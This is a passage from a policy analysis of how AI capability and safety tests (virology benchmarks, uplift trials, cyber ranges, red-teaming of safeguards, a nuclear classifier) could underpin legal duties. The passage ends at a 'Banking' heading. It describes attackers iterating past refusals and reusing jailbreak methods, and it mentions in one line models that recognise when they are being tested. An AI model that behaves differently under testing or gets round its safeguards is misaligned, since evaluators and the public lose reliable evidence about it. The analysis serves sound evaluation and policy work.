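In one sample report, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on an imaginary test would rule out expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Novices with undergraduate science training average 60% on the test, and real laboratory work is harder than its multiple-choice questions. Because the real work is harder, a score of 60% or more wouldn't show expert-level skill and would only be a reason for further testing. The test can clear a model but can't show that it is dangerous. If a law treated every threshold as a simple pass mark, a model could fail because of a score that only called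 for more testing.

NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as evaluators approving the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model.

The threshold also needs a margin. Suppose a rule requires a model to score below 31% on the virology test, which was OpenAI's warning line for GPT-6 Astra. A score of 28% is under the limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 33%. For the whole interval to be below 31%, the model would have to score about 26% or lower. Astra scored almost 56%, so far above the line that a margin would have made no difference. Legal disputes will mostly concern models near the line, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks that is also where it is most useful for outsiders to repeat a developer's tests.

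The size of the margin depends on the claim. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions that testers could have asked. The second figure is harder to estimate, but it is usually the relevant one for a safety law because an attacker won't be limited to the 322 questions in a benchmark. NIST tried its statistical method, which also estimates how difficult each question is, on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

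### What 300 clean attempts prove

The rule in the table requires fewer than 1% of attempts to succeed, with at most a 5% chance of passing a system that doesn't meet that limit. With 300 attempts, a system passes only if none succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for 300 attempts it is about 1%.

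Testers who want to allow one success need about 473 attempts to support the same claim, and they have to choose that number beforehand. Otherwise they could keep adding attempts after each success until the success rate looked acceptable.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance under 5% requires a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, and testers would need about 5,840 attempts with no successes to show it. Legislators therefore have to decide how many attempts they expect an attacker to make.

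A rule that permits no successes will also sometimes fail good systems. If the true success rate of attempts against a system is 0.1%, a tenth of what the rule allows, a test of 300 attempts will produce at least one success about 26% of the time. Running more attempts and permitting a few successes would reduce this problem but make the test more expensive.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in real attacks they are not. An attacker can learn from a refusal and change the next attempt. One who finds a method that works can reuse it and post it online, so the success rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100%. The formula can also overstate the danger, because sending the same blocked request 100 times doesn't give an attacker a 63% chance of success, and the developer may close the account after the fifth.

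Testers' attempts are often related too. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 methods, each tried with ten wordings, and all ten wordings of a method succeed or fail together. The testers have in effect made 30 attempts, so the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

Even 300 unrelated attempts support a claim only about the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Red-teaming is better at finding other kinds. A rule could require that a red team with specified skills and access find no general way around the safeguards in a specified number of hours. That result has no simple confidence bound, but it is closer to what lawmakers want to know.

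In medicine, banking and infrastructure, an average error rate can hide which errors will occur and how bad they will be. Two models may both be 90% accurate. If one always fails the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can avoid using it for those tasks. A model that fails at random will get only 59% of tasks right five times in a row, and nobody will know in advance which tasks it will fail.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that, in tests of 14 frontier models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. Those models are now old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The comment also recommends that evaluators report the worst failures as well as the average, since a system that rarely fails may still be unacceptable if its failures are catastrophic. Aircraft systems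 already have to meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure, and a rule for hospitals or power companies could set targets for AI models in the same way.

### Measuring uplift in people

Suppose 10% of the volunteers in an uplift study can complete a laboratory task without the model, and a rule treats a rise to 20% with the model as dangerous. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it. Detecting a rise to 15% would take almost 700 in each group.

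A smaller study can easily be falsely reassuring. With 50 people in each group, researchers would miss a real rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% about 70% of the time. If five people succeeded without the model and six with it, the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval would run from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so the model might have more than doubled the success rate.

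The wording of the duty determines who benefits from this uncertainty. If a model fails only when researchers prove uplift, the developer benefits from a small study, which is less likely to prove it. Requiring researchers to show that uplift is below a limit before the model passes gives the developer a reason to pay for a large study. This second wording is safer but may be impractical. UK AISI considers human studies too slow and demanding to cover every dangerous capability, and a laboratory study with 400 volunteers could easily take longer than the interval between two model releases.

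US guidance on this subject is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" in the title apparently stands for superintelligence.

### What happens after a failure

A test can enforce a duty only if its result can change what someone does. France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to decide at the start which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

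A worrying test result can lead to further testing instead of a ban. UK AISI described a pilot system with three levels of testing. It would begin with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of work, including customised elicitation and some expert red-teaming. If the concern remained, several weeks of full red-teaming would follow, possibly with an uplift study. This approach saves experts' time, but if the automated tests miss a danger, the experts may never examine it. UK AISI regarded the reliability of the quicker tests as an open question.

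A law using such a system would have to specify whether the developer may release the model while testing continues. Release to a small group of vetted users might be a reasonable compromise.

The law would also have to limit retests. If 1% of attempts succeed against a system on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without any succeeding. A developer who repeated the test 14 times without changing the system would have an even chance of passing at least once. Developers should therefore have to disclose every run, and make a real change to the system before retesting it with new attempts.

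### What outsiders need in order to judge a result

All these choices matter to someone reading a score, but developers often leave them out. STREAM, which still appears to be at version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting them. McCaslin and colleagues want a developer to disclose:

- the threat, the results that would rule the dangerous ability in or out, and an example question;
- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers;
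- the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods;
- typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how humans performed on the test, or why a human comparison would not make sense;
- the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Developers may leave out dangerous details without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report.

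STREAM measures only the quality of the report. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks, so it would not be enough for the red-teaming in the table or for an uplift study.

NIST's guidance covers how to run and report benchmarks of any kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the document still appears to be a draft. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should state what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or measures a substitute. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors, avoid claims that go beyond the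 benchmark, and think carefully before giving a model internet access, since it might look up the answers. NAAIMES built on this draft in July and added advice on keeping complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs so that others can check what happened.

Public reporting falls far short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The study covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it is poor evidence about safety tests in particular, but it suggests that a regulator should not rely on a single unexplained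 score.

Both STREAM and the NIST guidance are voluntary. Legislators could require developers to conform to them, and a separate NIST draft on AI documentation suggests how. The draft uses "shall" only to define what a company must do before it can claim to conform. A law requiring companies to make that claim truthfully would turn each "shall" into a legal duty. The draft isn't ready for such a law, since NIST accepted comments until 16 September and plans to send a later version to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

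### Fixed thresholds and expert judgement

A fixed threshold suits a legal rule because everyone knows it in advance and a court can tell whether a developer crossed it. A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad score a week before launch.

Fixed capability thresholds go out of date quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. Eight months later, one scored 100%. Once every new model crosses a threshold, the threshold can still trigger basic safeguards, but it no longer helps a regulator decide which models need stronger ones.

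Developers can also game a fixed test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A developer could train a model on questions like those in the test, or accidentally train it on the test questions themselves if they leaked into the training data. Keeping the questions secret helps, and NIST has begun a programme that tests models on hidden data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

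Experts can respond to problems nobody anticipated when setting the threshold. They might notice that a model failed because of a formatting error, or that a new attack has made an old test irrelevant. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviews in which experts follow a developer's whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release, and look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. NIST is developing a method for customised tests, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

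Judgement is harder to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the results of these reviews vary with the reviewers' expertise, and a developer that dislikes one expert's conclusion may be able to hire another. Customised tests also make it harder to compare companies. The science doesn't yet solve these problems. UK AISI thought it was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. That view is almost two years old, but NAAIMES still left the interpretation of results out of its guidance in July 2026.

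The best rule would probably fix the procedure in law and leave the numerical thresholds to a technical body that revises them regularly. Legislators can require advance registration, a minimum elicitation effort and disclosure of every run without knowing which benchmark will be useful next year. They can also decide what follows a failure. Experts could reject a model that passed the numerical test if they gave written reasons, but would need further testing before approving one that failed. This would be stricter than relying on the test or expert judgment alone, and would sometimes delay a safe model.

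Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the developer's. They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. Under that rule, a developer could no longer rely on its 300 clean attempts once someone published a new way around the filters.

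## Tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk

Testers have five main ways to find out whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. They can ask it questions, give it multi-step tasks, compare people who have the model with people who don't, run it against a simulated computer network, or have experts attack its safeguards. The methods later in this list are generally closer to real misuse and take longer, though they don't always cost more.

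### Question sets

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 test that leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score shows that a model has knowledge an attacker would find useful but not, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that it could guide someone through an attack from start to finish.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Until then, according to METR (2026), developers could use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts on them. Once models did better than experts, a score could no longer rule out much danger, but it could still give a developer reason to take precautions, as Astra's did.

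Scores for the same test aren't always comparable. OpenAI used 322 questions, while the *Beam* report describes a version with 279 and uses only 107 of them, because the other 172 require images. Comparisons with people can also mislead. In a companion test on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons, each human expert answered only questions in their own field, while a model has to answer them all. The human experts would probably do worse on the full set, so this comparison overstates their performance relative to models.

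Question sets are popular largely because developers can rerun them on every new model. METR estimates that the virology test cost about $400,000 to create. The test's main weakness is that an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice with a failed experiment may not know what to ask.

### Multi-step tasks

Longer tasks can test a model's ability to plan, notice a failure and try something else. The security company Irregular gave three sets of hacking tasks to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One set, FrontierCyber, requires the model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Another, CyScenarioBench, covers complete attacks, including recovery from mistakes. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

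| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

Astra is clearly better at hacking than Sol, but neither model's scores fell steadily as the tasks' rated difficulty rose. Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Either there are too few tasks at each level, or the tasks that are hard for models differ from the ones that the human graders rated as hard. A law that set its threshold at "hard" tasks would have the same problem.

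Irregular's third set has 22 narrower tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once, though not necessarily reliably.

OpenAI replaced one cyber benchmark, whose solutions might have entered the training data, with 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. During the new test, Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Testing on real software is more realistic than using invented puzzles, but it can produce information that an attacker would want.

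Some biology tests give a model a multi-step task that it can complete entirely on a computer. SecureBio, for example, tested whether a model could design genetic sequences that evade DNA screening. Such tests can't show whether anyone could carry out the model's plan in a laboratory.

### Trials with and without a model

Randomised trials measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the model.

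Such a trial is cheaper to run at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The average score on the virology test was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and on the companion test about dangerous pathogens it was 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Across all the benchmarks, accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without, a difference of roughly three and a half times. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

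The laboratory version produced a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

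*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants tried to make a common research virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers also switched off the models' safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

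Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, which narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test. This gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but leaving out dropouts can make the two groups less comparable.

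Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. In an analysis added later, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably helped somewhat, but the trial doesn't rule out no effect or a slight disadvantage.

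### Why the biology results seem to disagree

A model that outscores most virologists ought to be more helpful than this. Part of the explanation is that too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. The actual numbers left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result for the core tasks is compatible with models making success 2.6 times as likely, which would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 17%, so the trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

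The two kinds of test also require different skills. In the desk study, models helped novices a great deal with questions that experts had already written. In the laboratory, novices had to notice what was wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that much of the models' benefit is lost in these steps. They also found that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. More training might have improved the results, but people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

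The evidence is mixed for another common explanation, that laboratory work depends on skilled hands and eyes, which text can't easily teach. In its favour, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on such skills. They did badly at assembling DNA, often naming the wrong sequences and materials for participants to use. That is at least partly a lack of knowledge, which the virology test evidently didn't reveal. Newer models could remove this obstacle without anyone becoming more skilful in the laboratory.

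This makes the trial's age a serious problem. Participants did most of their work with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are more than a year older than Astra. The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores in 2025 didn't make most novices competent, but weak evidence that Astra wouldn't help them now.

The participants' conditions also differed from an attacker's in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

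Even so, the result changed some experts' minds. Biologists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. After seeing the results and one another's estimates, forecasters gave a much narrower range for the risk of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of that risk. A regulator could use such estimates to decide in advance which result would require stronger safeguards.

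### Fitting trials to releases

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which got its account from a senior author of the study. That is less than the $2.9 million that METR says LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost. Time and staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

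METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Developers would still run benchmarks before every release. This arrangement seems a better basis for a law than requiring a trial for each model.

The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR acknowledges that the proposal doesn't work for irreversible releases. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep their copies whatever the next trial finds.

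Trials with experts would be harder still. Researchers can see whether a novice has grown the cells, but they would have to judge whether a team of experts had made progress on a new and dangerous design, and do so without helping to create one. METR wants researchers to start pilot studies now. The question is urgent because OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes helping experts create new threats, and a trial with novices can't show whether a model can do that.

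Chemical weapons have received less public study. UK AISI has included chemistry in its research on more than 30 frontier systems, but no laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's seems to have been published. Testers should be able to use some of the same methods, with harmless compounds in place of harmless viruses, but the biological results may not apply to chemistry because the practical obstacles differ.

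### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. UK AISI's earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal, so the designers knew a solution existed. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

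GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. UK AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, leaving hacking out of a model's training may not keep it harmless.

UK AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing commercially sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. This time UK AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help.

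GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

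UK AISI saw both models do original security research, forming theories about how to get further and building tools to test those theories. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The models' cyber safeguards were off, so this was a test of capability alone. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections, and gives a more permissive version only to vetted security users. A company's network would also differ from Zero Energy in several ways:

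- Zero Energy had automated protection but no defenders watching for intruders and responding to them.
- It was small and had no cloud services or real users.
- UK AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

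Because of the error, the test measures what a model can do inside a network better than it measures whether the model can break in. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone doesn't explain the result. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The absence of defenders is probably the bigger limitation. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. The test can't show how often that would happen, or how much damage a model could do first. But attackers could also improve their odds by choosing a weaker company, giving the model better tools or guiding it themselves. UK AISI calls the result a floor for the models' abilities.

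Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. UK AISI considers its result evidence of the second ability, and OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical. The test network had no security team and an accidental way in, so a sceptic could argue that it wasn't well defended. OpenAI's definition leaves that to judgement, which is tolerable when a company is choosing to be cautious, but a developer contesting a fine would exploit the ambiguity.

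Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78%, but only on this network. UK AISI hasn't yet tested other developers' models on it. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it at the first opportunity. A regulator that relied on cyber ranges would need to keep paying for new ones.

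### Attacks on safeguards, and nuclear secrets

Regulators usually want to know whether a determined person could get dangerous help from the model as released. Red-teaming the safeguards comes closest to testing this, but it needs experts who can recognise such help. Many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons are state secrets, so a developer's own staff may not know whether the model has given one.

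In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. The agency tested successive Claude models in a Top Secret cloud environment, according to *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Testing there let officials compare the models' answers with classified knowledge without sharing that knowledge with the company. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported.

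After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private from the government. Instead of using real conversations, the company wrote artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop) based on examples from NNSA. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

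These figures are less reassuring than they look. They imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, so only 80 or 90 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be 3% or more even though the test produced no false alarms. Because the overwhelming majority of real users' nuclear conversations are harmless, even a low rate would produce many false alarms. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

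When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier was monitoring a share of traffic at the time, so its mistakes did less harm than if it had been blocking answers.

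The 300 prompts were also clear examples, and nobody had written them to fool the classifier. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a small additional check, and the company didn't give a number. As with any red-teaming, even a clean result would cover only the attacks the testers tried.

Only people with access to the classified material can fully judge how much nuclear uplift a model gives. Some people doubt that nuclear advice from a chatbot matters much. *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. Anthropic published the classifier's scores, but its announcement left out what the year of red-teaming had revealed about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

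### Who can write and grade the tests

Cyber tests are the easiest to grade because a computer can check whether the model reached its goal. Private companies can build them, though designing a realistic network takes rare skills. The US National Security Agency keeps its threshold for cyber capability secret. Running tests safely is harder than grading them. UK AISI kept the Zero Energy test off the internet, which is a sensible precaution now that models in other tests have broken into real companies' systems.

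Virologists have to write virology questions and check the answers, while a laboratory trial can use physical measurements, such as how many cells survived. An ethics board approved the protocol for Active Site's trial. A separate group of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, including the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that group. The funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial.

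When an AI model is tested for nuclear risk, a government agency has to set or approve the questions and grade the answers. Private auditors without security clearances can't do this, so a law requiring private outsiders to do every evaluation wouldn't work here. The developer can't check the grading either, so it would find it hard to contest a failed test.

Testers often publish only a summary of their results, partly to avoid giving details to attackers and to keep test questions out of training data. In nuclear work, even disclosing a correct answer may be illegal. But the details help people defend against attacks. UK AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy along with its short announcement, and Active Site published its methods at length.

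## Requirements for models used in medicine, banking and infrastructure

The rules in medicine, banking and infrastructure mostly apply to a particular use of a model, whereas the tests for weapons and hacking apply however customers use it. A general-purpose model may need no approval to answer everyday questions, but a company that sells it as a tool for reading heart traces is selling a medical device and must test it for that use.

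This arrangement puts the duty on the company that knows who will use the tool and what could go wrong. It also covers companies of any size, with no threshold for computing power. But that company often didn't build the model, can't see inside it and can't stop its maker from changing it.

Under EU law, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A deployer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

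### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, the software must meet four criteria to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
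- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that looks for irregular heartbeats in an electrocardiogram fails the first criterion and is a device. One that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows a doctor the relevant passages may escape regulation. The fourth criterion is hard to apply to language models because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Software for time-critical decisions remains a device, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Another law firm, Covington, finds it unclear how FDA views the full range of tools that write clinical notes (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical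 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients, though the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some of it. Whether software is a device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. A general chatbot sold without medical claims can therefore stay outside device law even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it has no exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. As adopted, it puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. From that class upwards, the manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products.

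The evidence FDA asks for depends on the route to market. On the most common route, 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices. Tests on recorded scans may be enough for some software. In January 2026, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

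### A trial of models with and without people

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested whether language models help the public decide what to do about medical symptoms. Their randomised trial had 1,298 participants in Britain and used ten medical scenarios, on conditions such as gallstones and anaemia. Participants had to identify relevant conditions and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results.

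| | Identified relevant conditions | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people who used models did no better than the control group and were worse at identifying conditions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed to these results.

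A regulator that required 90% accuracy at identifying conditions might have approved these models, and patients would have gained nothing. The trial is strong evidence against approving a tool for the public on benchmark scores alone. It would be better for regulators to require a test in which the kind of people who will use the tool are given it, and their decisions are compared with those of people who don't have it. Using a second AI to play the patient would be cheaper, but Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations also failed to predict the problems they saw with real people.

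The trial is much weaker evidence of how good today's models are. All three models tested date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. The participants also responded to written scenarios rather than to their own pain.

Medical training may not close the gap either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own. With so few physicians, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

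Active Site found a similar gap in its laboratory trial with novices. That gap was reassuring in the trial, but in a clinic it would mean the product doesn't work.

### New kinds of evidence, and plans for updates

FDA has not yet settled how to test medical devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. It issued a discussion paper in August 2026, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The usual method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, FDA thinks "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this method (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

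The FDA paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train. A device would first take benchmark tests, then undergo "clinical confirmation" that it works as intended. The requirements would depend on how much the output matters to the patient and how independently the device acts (Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*). FDA does not suggest that every device would need a trial that follows new patients, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

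The definition of clinical confirmation will therefore matter a great deal. HLTH (2026) describes options such as comparing a device with qualified clinicians and testing it without letting its outputs influence care. The second option is safe for patients, but it would miss the failure that Bean and colleagues found, because nobody acts on the device's answers.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). This could work for errors that show up quickly, but a manufacturer may never find out that its device wrongly sent patients home if they go to a different hospital the next day.

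FDA already has a more developed method for handling updates, in which a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

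For example, a company whose software finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it every six months. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the nodules in a test set that the company never uses for training. In effect, FDA approves the test in advance and the company runs it each time. This works well when the manufacturer controls its model, but a company that rents a model can't easily describe changes it doesn't choose.

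### Banking

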